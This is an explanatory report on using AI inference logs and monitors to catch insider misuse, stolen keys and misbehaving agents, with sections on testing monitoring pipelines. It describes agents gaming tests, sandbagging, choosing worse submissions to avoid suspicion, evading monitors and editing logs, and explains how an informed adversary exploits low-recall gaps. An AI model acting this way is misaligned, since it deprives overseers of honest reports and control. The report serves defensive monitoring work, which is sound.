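Some employees break a rule without meaning harm. A developer at the billing company might paste a customer's contract into a prompt to get a summary, or use the coding agent to build a friend's website. The text of the prompt is usually the best evidence, because the developer has little reason to disguise it and the timing of the requests probably looks normal.

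An employee who steals data has more reason to be careful. Suppose a sales manager who is about to join a competitor asks an agent to put every customer's prices into one spreadsheet. The manager may be allowed to see all those prices and may have asked for a similar spreadsheet last quarter. The log could show that the agent read far more records than usual, but it won't show the manager copying the file to a USB stick.

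An outsider with a stolen key may not know the owner's habits, so their requests may involve projects unfamiliar to the owner or arrive in the middle of the owner's night. If the key is for the model provider rather than the gateway, the log won't contain these requests.

| Signal | Employee breaking a rule | Employee stealing data | Outsider with a stolen key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Usually the best evidence | Useful if the request reveals the purpose | Useful if it has nothing to do with the owner's job |
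| Volume | Often normal | High if the employee takes a lot at once | High if the thief uses the key heavily |
| Hours | Often normal | Sometimes unusual | Often unusual, unless the owner's agents run all night |
| New tools or data | Sometimes | Useful, unless the job already involves that data | Often the clearest sign |

### Planted insiders at a real company

Researchers tried to find malicious insiders in workplace records long before companies had inference logs. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the test closest to this problem. It used the computer activity of about 5,500 employees at a large company that the researchers could not name. The records covered logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web visits, with about 1,000 actions per person per day.

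A separate red team, playing the attackers, wrote scenarios based on known insider cases. It then added invented events to the real records of suitable employees. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The researchers got the answers only after running their detectors.

In September 2012, the red team planted activity on 98 user-days, where a user-day is everything one person does in one day. Across the test, about one user-day in 1,250 contained planted activity, which is close to the million-run company's base rate of one bad account-day in 2,000.

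The best detector over two months had an AUC of 0.979. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad day above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a high AUC did not guarantee a useful list for an analyst, as two detectors show on the September data:

| Detector | AUC | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 1,000 | In top 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
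| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 72 |
| Detector for the leader of a group of thieves | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 46 | 48 |

An analyst with time to review 500 user-days would have found 43 planted days with the second detector and only 3 with the first. The second detector looked for one specific pattern, ranking the days that fitted it very high but missing 33 of the 98 planted days entirely. AUC measures the whole ranking, including the lower part that an analyst would not read.

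Reviewing the general detector's top 5,000 days at ten minutes each would take five people a month, and only 1.4% of those days would contain planted activity. The detector's false positive rate at that cutoff was about 4%, hundreds of times the 0.01% that would give the million-run company 82% precision on account-days.

But an investigator may need only one suspicious day to uncover a whole group. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to eight months. For October 2012, the best detector ranked a planted day from one group of conspirators 17th out of about 150,000, and a day from another group 13th. A surge in file activity, spread over five days and three people, exposed them.

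*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) tested a ranking that combined many detectors. The researchers combined them because the best single detector changed from month to month, and they could identify it only after learning which cases were planted. The test covered 16 months and included 54 planted cases of 28 scenarios. The combined ranking's monthly AUC ranged from about 0.75 to 0.93, usually close to that of the best single detector.

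These results are encouraging, but the researchers treated all the real employees as innocent, so some of the alarms they counted as false could have been real insider threats. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the true precision, recall or false alarm rate. The results also depend on what the red team chose to plant. A detector for unusual web activity did badly in 2013 because the planted scenarios involved little web use. Senator and colleagues described their system as "not yet ready for deployment".

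The monitoring software on employees' computers could record files going to removable drives, which a gateway can't. But the detectors mostly counted events, while an AI monitor with access to inference logs can read the manager's request for every customer's prices and assess whether anyone needs them.

### Scores on invented companies

Many other studies use the CERT insider-threat datasets, in which the company and its insiders are artificial. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the CERT data contain a limited range of behavior and none of the chat messages or work tickets that a modern office produces. *Chimera* (2025) adds that, without realistic data, detectors often raise many false alarms and work poorly in other organizations.

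Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detectors on both artificial and real logs, allowing at most ten false alarms a day. One set of artificial logs came from a simulated company, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, that was attacked by both insiders and outsiders. A method that combined weak signals about the same person, device or service found 49% of the attacks within that limit.

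On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detectors found the red team's activity within that limit only once. Comparing this result with the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of real data, because the Los Alamos test used only one kind of log, while the simulated company had 35 log sources and complete records linking people to their devices. Canale presents the good simulation results as best cases, and a company should not expect to match them with its own records.

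### Harmless requests, suspicious sequences

AI providers also have evidence, because they see misuse across many customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is or how much of it goes unnoticed.

One account supplied articles to about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Many of the requests could have come from a legitimate publisher. They asked Claude to rewrite a news story for a particular audience, with a set format, a character limit and a few links to other pages.

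The requests looked very different when viewed together, because the same account had Claude rewrite one story with opposite political slants, add politics to stories that had none, and supply content to dozens of sites that appeared to be independent. A monitor that judged each request separately would have missed the contradiction.

Anthropic also used evidence from outside the prompts. The sites shared a hosting setup, and on September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

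In another case, in the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker used Claude with stolen API keys to attack European political parties, media organizations and think tanks. The hacker searched public software packages for exposed keys and ran the campaign on them for a month. A custom tool rotated requests among the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic.

In a software company's log, a single request from the hacker to review or debug code might look like ordinary work. The full sequence involved 42 targets, and the hacker got into at least 14 of them. The requests were spread across several keys, so the owner of any one key might not have seen the whole campaign. The provider was better placed to connect them. An owner could still have noticed requests about a political party's website that had nothing to do with the company's business.

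Even a provider can miss such activity. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from an outside investigative group. Most of the operation's text looked like a local journalist's work. An outside tip had also exposed the data-labelling contractors who obtained an Anthropic key.

### Why Anthropic wanted to keep prompts for 30 days

A provider that deletes each prompt after checking it can't compare today's request with last week's. But many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider stored none of their prompts or replies. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models.

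Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A single version may look like an odd question, so the attack is easier to recognize when the requests are seen together. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has also seen thieves use stolen customer accounts or keys to attack the customer's own systems, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

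This is a good argument for keeping prompts, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. In one case from the September report, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used a stolen key for about three weeks, which is within the limit. The fake news network had been setting up accounts since June 2025 and was still publishing in September, so a 30-day record would have held only part of its activity.

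Customers objected because many had promised their own clients that no outside company would keep their data, and some work under rules about who may read legally privileged material or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that companies would have to notify their clients and change contracts before another firm could hold the data.

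OpenAI agrees that some risks become visible only across several interactions, but it decided to keep offering zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews a system in which software compares related requests while the text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of an alert, not the prompts.

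In September, Anthropic announced a similar change, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called a reversal. Under the new system, customers can keep prompts in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, then sends any flags to the customer's staff. As of November, 30-day retention was still the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but eligible customers could use zero retention while they waited for the new system.

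This largely answers the privacy objection, but customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate of how many flags to expect. Storing each company's logs separately could also make it harder to connect requests that a thief spreads across several companies' keys.

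### What is normal for this account?

A company can also use its own log to compare each account's activity with its past behavior. Cloudflare now includes this feature in its gateway at no extra cost. Lu, Johnson and Kumar explain in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* that the feature uses the cost of each session.

The software looks at the account's sessions over the last 30 days and finds the 95th percentile, the cost that only 5% of them exceed. A new session triggers an alert if it meets two conditions:

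- It costs more than twice the account's 95th percentile.
- It is among the most expensive 1% of sessions in the whole company. In Cloudflare's own traffic, that meant at least $200.

An agent's costs can be steadier than a person's. An agent that summarizes support tickets every three hours does similar work each time, so its costs may barely change. A person might ask two quick questions on Monday and spend all of Tuesday on a difficult bug. The same jump in cost is therefore stronger evidence of a problem from the ticket agent than from a person. This is less true of a coding agent, whose costs depend on what the developer asks it to do.

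There is some evidence that an account's own history is a good standard for judging whether its activity is unusual. When Senator and colleagues tested several standards, comparing each day with the same employee's other days worked best. But their general detector combined 83 measurements, and its AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793 when they removed the 29 that varied least. Cloudflare's alerts use only cost, so they leave out many combinations of weak signals that might reveal an insider.

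Misuse can also cost very little. The prompts in the billing run, in which the agent used a production password, contained 36,500 tokens. At the price of Claude Opus 4.8, reading them would cost about 18 cents. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly spends $50. That tenfold increase would not trigger an alert under Cloudflare's $200 minimum.

### When the job changes

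A new task can make an innocent user's account look suspicious. A developer who moves from fixing small bugs to rewriting a billing system may spend ten times as much on AI the next day. Comparing the developer with teammates helps if the whole team changed projects, but not if only the developer did.

The content of the requests could explain some of these changes. Cloudflare plans to sort prompts into categories such as coding and writing. A rise in an engineer's coding requests would then look less suspicious than a rise in a category the engineer had never used. Lu and colleagues point out that, without this context, an employee running a private business can look the same as one stealing data.

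A baseline can also adapt to misuse. Suppose an account runs ten $5 sessions a day and a thief adds one $300 session each day. After 16 days, the thief's sessions make up more than 5% of all sessions in the last 30 days. The 95th percentile jumps from $5 to $300, and the thief's sessions stop triggering alerts unless the software leaves flagged sessions out of the calculation. Employees can exploit this weakness too. Young and colleagues warn that insiders can make malicious activity look normal by changing their behavior gradually.

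Lu and colleagues publish no detection rate or false alarm rate for Cloudflare's feature. The rule about the most expensive 1% limits the number of alerts. If each run at the million-run company counted as a session, the rule would allow at most about 10,000 alerts a month, and the comparison with each account's history would remove some of those. The number of remaining alerts that would involve misuse is unknown.

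How to investigate an alert also depends on the kind of misuse. If a company suspects that someone has stolen a key, it can ask the owner whether they ran the session, which may settle the matter in a minute. But asking the same question could warn an employee who is stealing data. Senator and colleagues note that investigators often need personnel records, project assignments and working hours to tell theft from legitimate work, and privacy rules may limit access to those records.

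## Can logs reveal an agent that hides its conduct or quietly does a different job?

An employee can lie about a suspicious session, and an agent's report on its own work can also be false. Whether such false accounts make the log ineffective depends on what the agent did.

In the billing run, a coding agent used a production password to get a test to pass. The developer would have known at once if the agent had admitted this in its final message. If the agent had instead claimed that the test ran on the test database, the developer would have had a false report, but the log would still contain the command. Such a lie can even make the misconduct easier to detect, because a monitor can compare the agent's message with its tool calls and flag the contradiction.

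An agent that secretly deviates from its task, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), is harder to find because it may never do anything forbidden. The log may contain no suspicious commands or false statements.

### An analysis with one count missing

Suppose the billing company has tried out a filter that refuses suspicious refund requests. A manager asks an agent whether the filter is ready to launch, and the gateway records four calls:

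| Call | Agent's request or reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open the trial data | 5,000 refund requests |
| 2 | Count the fraudulent requests that the filter refused | 80 of 100 |
| 3 | Measure the delay for each request | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | "The filter stops 80% of fraud with no noticeable delay. It is ready to launch." | Task ends |

Both numbers in the summary are right, but the agent never counted how many honest customers the filter refused. The filter refused 245 of the 4,900, so three out of four refusals in the trial were mistakes.

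The agent may have overlooked this count, assumed that someone else had done it, or skipped it to give the manager a welcome answer. The four log entries could look the same in each case. If the agent had made the count and left it out of the summary, the log would contain the figure of 245, and a monitor could notice the omission. But the agent never made the count, so the log has no entry for it.

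To notice the gap, a monitor has to work out what a competent analyst would have done. A capable model could probably do that here, because the missing count is obvious. But every real analysis leaves out dozens of possible tests, usually for good reasons, and a monitor that flagged every omission would flag nearly every analysis.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe related behavior in simulations, where AI agents covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. A wrong label looks like any other reply to an ordinary request, so a monitor has to repeat the agent's work to find it, by reading the transcript and choosing a label itself.

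### What monitoring has caught

Monitoring has exposed some concealment. Anthropic's pipeline found several instances of dishonesty by Mythos Preview that no other method had detected. An alignment audit had missed the test model that inserted bugs only after several sessions, but the pipeline caught it.

That model came from the latest of four exercises in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave to see whether its auditing methods would expose them. The methods worked in the earlier exercises. In the latest one, Anthropic's tools for checking training data also flagged the data that had taught the model to misbehave.

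Investigators running an audit have to guess when a model might misbehave, while a monitor can watch whatever situations arise in real work. This is a strong reason to keep monitoring a model after it passes an audit. The exercise is weaker evidence about models that hide their conduct, because Anthropic had not trained this one to disguise the flaws. The conditions that triggered the behavior also did not occur in Anthropic's internal use at the time, so a live monitor would have had nothing to catch until that use changed.

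Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites an OpenAI incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

### Why Anthropic makes an exception for sandbagging

Anthropic says its monitors probably have high recall, but it excludes strategic sandbagging from that claim. One reason is that a single act of sandbagging can look exactly like an honest mistake. Another is that sandbagging takes little thought. Models do better on complex tasks when they write out the steps, so a complicated plot would probably leave traces in a model's reasoning for anyone who can read it. Doing slightly worse work requires no plan, so it may leave no such traces.

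Anthropic has evidence that its other methods can miss sandbagging too. In an earlier experiment, an automated auditor examined ten models that had been instructed to behave oddly and identified the problem in seven. One of the three it missed was deliberately underperforming on research in a way that looked like an ordinary lack of ability.

Mythos Preview has also held back without being told to. In one test of its ability to do AI research, it had several submissions with unfairly good scores and chose a worse one to look less suspicious. Anthropic found this in a single transcript, which doesn't show how often the model behaves this way.

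Anthropic rates monitoring as only a "weak" safeguard against widespread, low-level sandbagging of safety research. It rates its staff as a "moderate" safeguard, since they don't fully trust the model and check its work. The ratings are reversed for a few targeted acts of sabotage, because a planted bug is easier to recognize in a log and easier for a general quality check to miss.

The company also argues that sandbagging must be frequent to do serious damage, and that researchers would notice work that was frequently bad. That is persuasive for a large drop in quality but less so for a small one. Suppose an agent makes errors in a share p₁ of its ordinary tasks and p₂ of its safety tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a company has to check about this many tasks of each kind:

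n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the error rates are 10% and 20%, about 200 tasks of each kind are enough to detect the difference. If they are 10% and 12%, the company needs about 3,800 of each. Even then, the difference might arise because the safety tasks are harder. Anthropic has some evidence against a large difference, since its newer models have improved on safety-related tests much as they have on tests of general ability.

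In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still treated widespread sandbagging separately from its claim about other reversible threats. It argued that catastrophic harm from sandbagging was "likely to be mitigated".

### Research on finding hidden ability

Researchers have also tried to detect sandbagging by testing the model itself. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game used to evaluate ten detection methods. In an auditing game, investigators examine models without knowing which ones have a hidden problem. The researchers concluded that robust detection needed more work, and recommended that developers meanwhile train a model on the kind of task where it might be holding back.

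That remedy works by removing sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. If a model earns a reward only for its best work, training should push it to stop holding back. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its training on coding and machine-learning tasks, but it does not train its models directly on safety research. The method also needs tasks with answers that software or people can check. Whether a research idea was the right one to pursue, for example, may not be clear for years.

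Most companies that buy access to a model can't retrain it this way. Their problem is also slightly different, because a test for hidden ability checks whether a model can do better than it has shown, and the refund agent could easily have counted the refused customers. A perfect score on a statistics test would not have revealed that it would skip the count at work.

### Checking the work itself

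The manager could give the trial data and the original question to a second analyst, without the agent's summary. The analyst would work out what a launch decision requires and would probably count the refused customers. This can reveal an omission that the transcript doesn't show, because the analyst starts from the question instead of the agent's steps.

Software can do some of these checks easily. In the version of the billing run where the agent weakens a test until it cannot fail, the company can run the original test on the agent's code. If that test still fails, the agent didn't fix the bug, whatever it claimed in its message, and the company can reject the work without proving bad intent.

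Anthropic relies heavily on checks of this kind. In April it reported that it did not trust Claude with any critical part of its research without safeguards such as human review and validation of important results. It considers selective sandbagging unlikely to reverse the overall conclusion of a project that is at least one employee's main priority, or to make a particular experiment in such a project take more than four times as long to implement correctly. That still allows a long delay, and work that is nobody's main priority may get less protection. Anthropic also expects this safeguard to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

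Repeating every task would cancel much of the benefit of using agents, so a company has to choose a sample. If it independently repeats 5% of analyses and an agent has skewed 40 of them, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one skewed analysis. An important decision, such as launching the refund filter, deserves its own check.

A second AI can help, but another copy of the same model may skip the same test for the same reason. A different model, a person, or a list of required tests written before the work begins gives better protection. If the manager had asked for the number of honest customers refused, a simple program could have detected that it was missing from the summary.

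The log becomes useful again once a check has found an error. An investigator can use it to see whether the agent ever had the missing number, what its instructions were and whether it left out similar tests in other runs. This may show whether the error was a misunderstanding or part of a pattern, though it may not establish a motive.

### An adversary who knows the monitor

Computer security has long faced attackers who learn how a detector works and make harmful activity resemble normal activity. A detector may also interpret an event differently from the system it watches, and so approve something harmful. An AI monitor has both problems, since it judges text while other software carries out the tool calls.

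An informed adversary also makes average recall misleading. Suppose a monitor meets three kinds of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Share of bad runs | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 95% |
| B | 35% | 90% |
| C | 5% | 10% |

The monitor's overall recall is 89%, which is a fair estimate for careless agents as long as their mix of mistakes stays the same. But an adversary who knows the table will choose C every time, and the monitor will catch only 10% of those runs. Outside testers who had time to study AI monitors have found serious weaknesses in them.

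Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring depends significantly on "security by obscurity", meaning it works partly because models don't know the details. Anthropic expects the monitoring to work less well if a skilled person secretly added those details to a model's training data, but considers such tampering very unlikely.

Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor without anyone intending it. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor flags it, it may learn to behave better or to do the same things in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic therefore doesn't train its models directly against its monitors. When it added training tasks to discourage reckless behavior in Mythos Preview, it rewarded the model only for avoiding that behavior, not for finishing the task, so the model had less to gain from hiding a shortcut.

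During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of episodes. Anthropic tries to prevent this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected the final model. It later traced the accidental training on reasoning to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards.

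A company that only writes instructions for its agents can make a milder version of this mistake. If staff keep rewriting the instructions until the alerts stop, they may have only taught the agent to produce logs that don't trigger alerts. Staff need other evidence that its conduct has improved, such as independent checks of the work.

### Do present models exploit these weaknesses?

There is decent evidence that current models rarely exploit such weaknesses. Mythos Preview could not name the most important gaps in Anthropic's monitoring when asked to guess them. It completed SHADE-Arena's hidden side tasks without detection in only about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning. Rein considers current AI systems relatively bad at concealment, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs, reasoning and other records.

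The incidents are weaker evidence than the tests, because they leave out any agent that hid its conduct successfully.

The trend is less reassuring than the current success rate, because earlier models had a success rate of about zero in that SHADE-Arena setting. In another test, an outside partner had models continue AI research whose earlier steps contained small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. The setup was artificial, since researchers had written the first bad steps.

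Models may try to avoid monitoring even if they have no long-term plan against the company. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task, apparently just to get a high score. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, which suggests that better training environments help.

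A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would at work. Anthropic investigated this in April by suppressing activity inside Mythos Preview associated with recognizing tests. Some misbehavior increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but deception changed little. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on monitored internal use, where the work is real.

An agent may act differently when it recognizes a staged case. Logs of real work avoid this problem, but measurements of the monitor may not, because a company usually uses staged misconduct to estimate what share of misconduct the monitor catches. The resulting estimate may be a poor guide to how well the monitor would catch the same agent in a real case.

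Anthropic's August report lists, among other limitations of its assessment, that models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believed and might be better at covert action. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make models possible to monitor are already weakening.

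Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards. A company can reasonably rely on those limits today, but it should reconsider with each new model.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

All of this assumes the log is genuine. An agent that can edit the record of its own actions doesn't need to fool a monitor. Rein argues that organizations should therefore protect the systems that record and display agents' activity, treating them as critical security infrastructure.

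If the developer in the billing run can delete entries from the gateway's log, an agent with the developer's access can too. It might do so without meaning to hide anything, for example because someone asked it to free up disk space. The agent's credential should let it send model calls and nothing more. The gateway should immediately copy each entry to a store under a separate account, where no one can change or delete it until a set date. An administrator, not the software that sends the request, should decide what to log.

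A company can also make tampering easier to detect by linking the entries. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code that almost certainly changes if the data does. Each entry gets a code computed from its own text and the previous entry's code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone later edits call 4 of the billing run, its code and every code after it will no longer match. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate all the codes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to a separate system. The codes can show that an entry has changed since the gateway stored it, but not that the entry was false to begin with or that a call bypassed the gateway.

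The gateway needs its own protection, because an intruder who controlled it could read every prompt, use the company's models and leave out the log entries that would reveal the intrusion.

The takeover of OpenAI's package server in July showed that infrastructure used by agents can be vulnerable. Gateways also depend on software packages from outside the company, and one of these could be malicious, like the package that Mythos 5 published. A company can reduce this risk by installing only versions it has reviewed and allowing the gateway to connect only to the systems it needs. It should also keep the record of administrators' actions somewhere that the gateway's own administrators can't alter.

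An agent's access to the later stages of monitoring also matters. Anthropic names tampering with the stage that filters alerts as one way an unmonitored agent could do a lot of damage quickly. The company does not let Mythos Preview manage access permissions. People do most of the incident research and discuss at least some of it in person, so an agent that interfered with the company's messages would struggle to mislead the whole investigation.

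Even an unaltered log contains statements the agent wrote. Rein recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other output as untrusted input. If an agent writes that the manager approved a deletion, a reviewer should look for the manager's own message. The software that displays the log should make clear which words came from the manager and which from the agent.

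## How can an organization test whether its logs would catch anything?

An organization can test its logs by staging some bad runs and counting how many its staff catch. Staff can miss bad runs even when the log is protected from tampering, so a month without alerts doesn't show that there were none.

### Four stages, one result

For an organization to catch a bad run, the logging system has to record it and pass it to the monitor, the monitor has to flag it, the filter has to keep the flag, and a reviewer has to recognize the problem. Suppose these stages succeed 90%, 90%, 80% and 80% of the time. The share of bad runs that the organization catches is then:

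0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52

The organization misses nearly half of its bad runs, even though no single stage looks bad. At the company with a million runs a month, about 10 of the 20 bad runs would reach someone who understood them. Raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 99% would increase the share caught to only 57%, while a filter that kept every real case would increase it to 65%.

The multiplication is exact if each figure is the success rate among runs that got through the stage before. Organizations more often test each stage separately, and then the total depends on whether the stages fail on the same runs. Out of 100 bad runs, for example, recording and the monitor might each miss 10, and the filter and the reviewers might each miss 20. If the filter and the reviewers miss the same 20 runs, and those include all the runs that recording and the monitor miss, then 80 are caught.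 If every stage misses different runs, 60 are missed and 40 are caught. The overall catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

Even if an organization catches 80 of 100 test runs, the 20 it misses might all be of one kind that it never catches, such as the accidental bulk deletions that Anthropic's filter dropped.

The filter and the reviewers can also fail at the same time. If a new model triples the number of alerts in a week, the reviewers will rush, and someone may tighten the filter to reduce their workload. A test in a quiet week would overestimate how well both stages work in a busy one.

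### Planting bad runs in live traffic

A full test sends staged bad runs through the whole system while it is doing its ordinary work. The billing company, whose coding agent used a production password to get a test to pass, could do it like this:

1. A manager who doesn't review alerts chooses the kinds of misconduct to stage and defines success for each. For the password run, success might mean that a reviewer reports the incident to the database's owner within an hour.
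2. A tester builds a safe target, such as a copy of the production database filled with invented customers, and a password that opens only the copy.
3. The tester produces the runs with the company's usual agent software, through the gateway, using the account of a developer who has agreed to it. An instruction to misbehave would appear in the log and give the test away. The tester can instead leave the password where an agent will find it and keep the runs in which the agent uses it, or write the agent's replies by hand.
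4. The tester spreads the runs over several months, including nights and busy days, and tells no reviewer which runs they are.
5. For each run, the tester notes the last stage it passed and the time of every step.
6. At the end, the tester removes the fake data, and the team works out why it lost each missed run.

Someone must be able to stop the exercise before a reviewer locks the developer's account or calls the police. Reviewers may also start to dismiss strange runs as probable tests, so they should treat every case as real until the manager tells them otherwise.

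Suppose the company plants 40 runs and gets these results:

| Stage | Planted runs left | Share that passed this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted | 40 | |
| Recorded and examined | 36 | 90% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 32 | 89% |
| Kept by the filter | 26 | 81% |
| Recognized by a reviewer | 21 | 81% |

The company caught 21 of 40 runs, or 53%. Because the same runs went through every stage, this figure already includes any overlap between failures. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) from a little over a third to about two-thirds. Narrowing it to about ten points either side would take roughly 100 runs.

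The company should measure response time from the harmful action, not from the alert, so that the measurement includes the delay before the alert. It should also count the runs it missed. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 runs within an hour, catch 9 later and miss 19, the median response time for the caught runs is an hour or less, but reviewers caught only 30% of all runs that quickly.

Planting too many runs at once would distort the test. The million-run company has about 20 real bad runs a month, so planting 40 in one month would triple the number, and people get better at spotting things they see more often. Planting five a month for eight months would be more realistic. A few planted cases may also keep reviewers alert, which is partly why airport X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into scans of real bags.

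### Anthropic's test with five runs

Anthropic has tried a small part of this, in the test where the later stages of its pipeline surfaced four of five staged attacks.

Four out of five sounds like 80%, but five runs are very few. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate p at which a result of four or five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 28%

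The upper end is the rate at which a result of four or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 99%

So the filter might keep nearly all attacks like these or fewer than a third of them. Even if it had kept all five, the true rate could have been as low as 48%. If Anthropic had planted 100 runs and the pipeline had surfaced 80, the interval would have been about 71% to 87%.

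Anthropic calls this a simple evaluation. The company did not test the full pipeline with runs designed to evade it, or measure how well its staff investigate cases. Anthropic expects those investigations to catch blatant misalignment but says they may not reliably catch subtler forms without unambiguous evidence. It is also less likely to investigate rare failures that have no clear path to a major incident.

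A high score for one component is easy to mistake for a high score for the whole chain. Three days after publishing its April assessment, Anthropic corrected a passage about a separate attack exercise on the system that monitors training. The corrected version makes clear that the exercise covered only one key component of that system.

A rough estimate of the overall catch rate for Anthropic's internal agents might start by multiplying the monitor's rate on real reckless runs (five out of seven) by the filter's rate on staged ones (four out of five). The result is 57%, before allowing for unmonitored traffic or human error. But the two rates come from different kinds of runs, so this estimate could be much too high or too low.

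### Reading runs that nobody flagged

Planted runs test only for misconduct that someone thought to stage. To look for other misconduct, the company can have people read a random sample of unflagged runs from start to finish.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 such runs and find nothing wrong. If a share p of unflagged runs were bad, the chance of drawing 1,000 good ones would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs read gives roughly the same limit.

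The 0.3% bound holds only if reviewers recognize every bad run they read. If they recognize only 80%, the bound rises to 0.3% ÷ 0.8, or about 0.375%. In a million runs, that would be up to 3,750 bad ones, nearly 190 times as many as the company has.

Reading the 1,000 runs at ten minutes each would take one person about a month. Lowering the bound to 20 in a million would take 150,000 runs and 25,000 hours, even if reviewers missed nothing. Random review therefore can't show that very rare misconduct is absent.

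It is much better at showing that a monitor has failed. If the reviewers find two bad runs among the 1,000, the best estimate is 2,000 missed runs in a million. The interval is wide, from about 240 to 7,200, but even 240 is far more than the two a month that the company believed the monitor was missing.

The company can learn more from the same effort by sampling the riskiest runs. In the earlier example, 10,000 of its million runs use production passwords. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged runs from that group and find nothing, the upper bound is about 30 missed bad runs in the group, or 37 if reviewers recognize only 80% of the bad runs they read. This bound does not cover the other 990,000 runs.

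The organization also has to measure the 80%, and the simplest way is to mix a few known bad runs into the 1,000.

A second AI model could read far more runs than people can. Reading the last call of each run would cost about 10 cents, or roughly $15,000 for 150,000 runs. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would need 250 hours to check those 1,500 runs. The second model should not be a copy of the monitor, and the result would still depend on the share of misbehavior it catches.

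Anthropic has done some of this reading to check the software that monitors training and scores one of its behavior tests. Its researchers spent tens of hours on transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, keyword searches or other methods that don't depend on the software's scores. They did not find many important misses. This is reassuring about common problems, but the sample is small. At ten minutes per transcript, fifty hours covers 300 transcripts, and finding no misses in 300 would show only that the miss rate is probably below about 1%.

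### Do staged runs resemble real ones?

The main weakness of planted runs is that they may be easier or harder to catch than real misconduct. This problem came up in computer security more than 25 years ago.

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. It built a network modelled on an Air Force base, generated artificial traffic on it and launched attacks against it. The 1999 test included more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Lincoln Laboratory reported fewer than ten false alarms a day but poor detection of new attacks. Every system completely missed 10 of the 58 types.

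McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had never shown that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that matter. Real networks carry a lot of malformed and odd data that is harmless but can set off alarms, so a low false alarm rate on clean artificial traffic might not predict the rate on a real network. McHugh also questioned whether the mix of attacks resembled what a real site would face.

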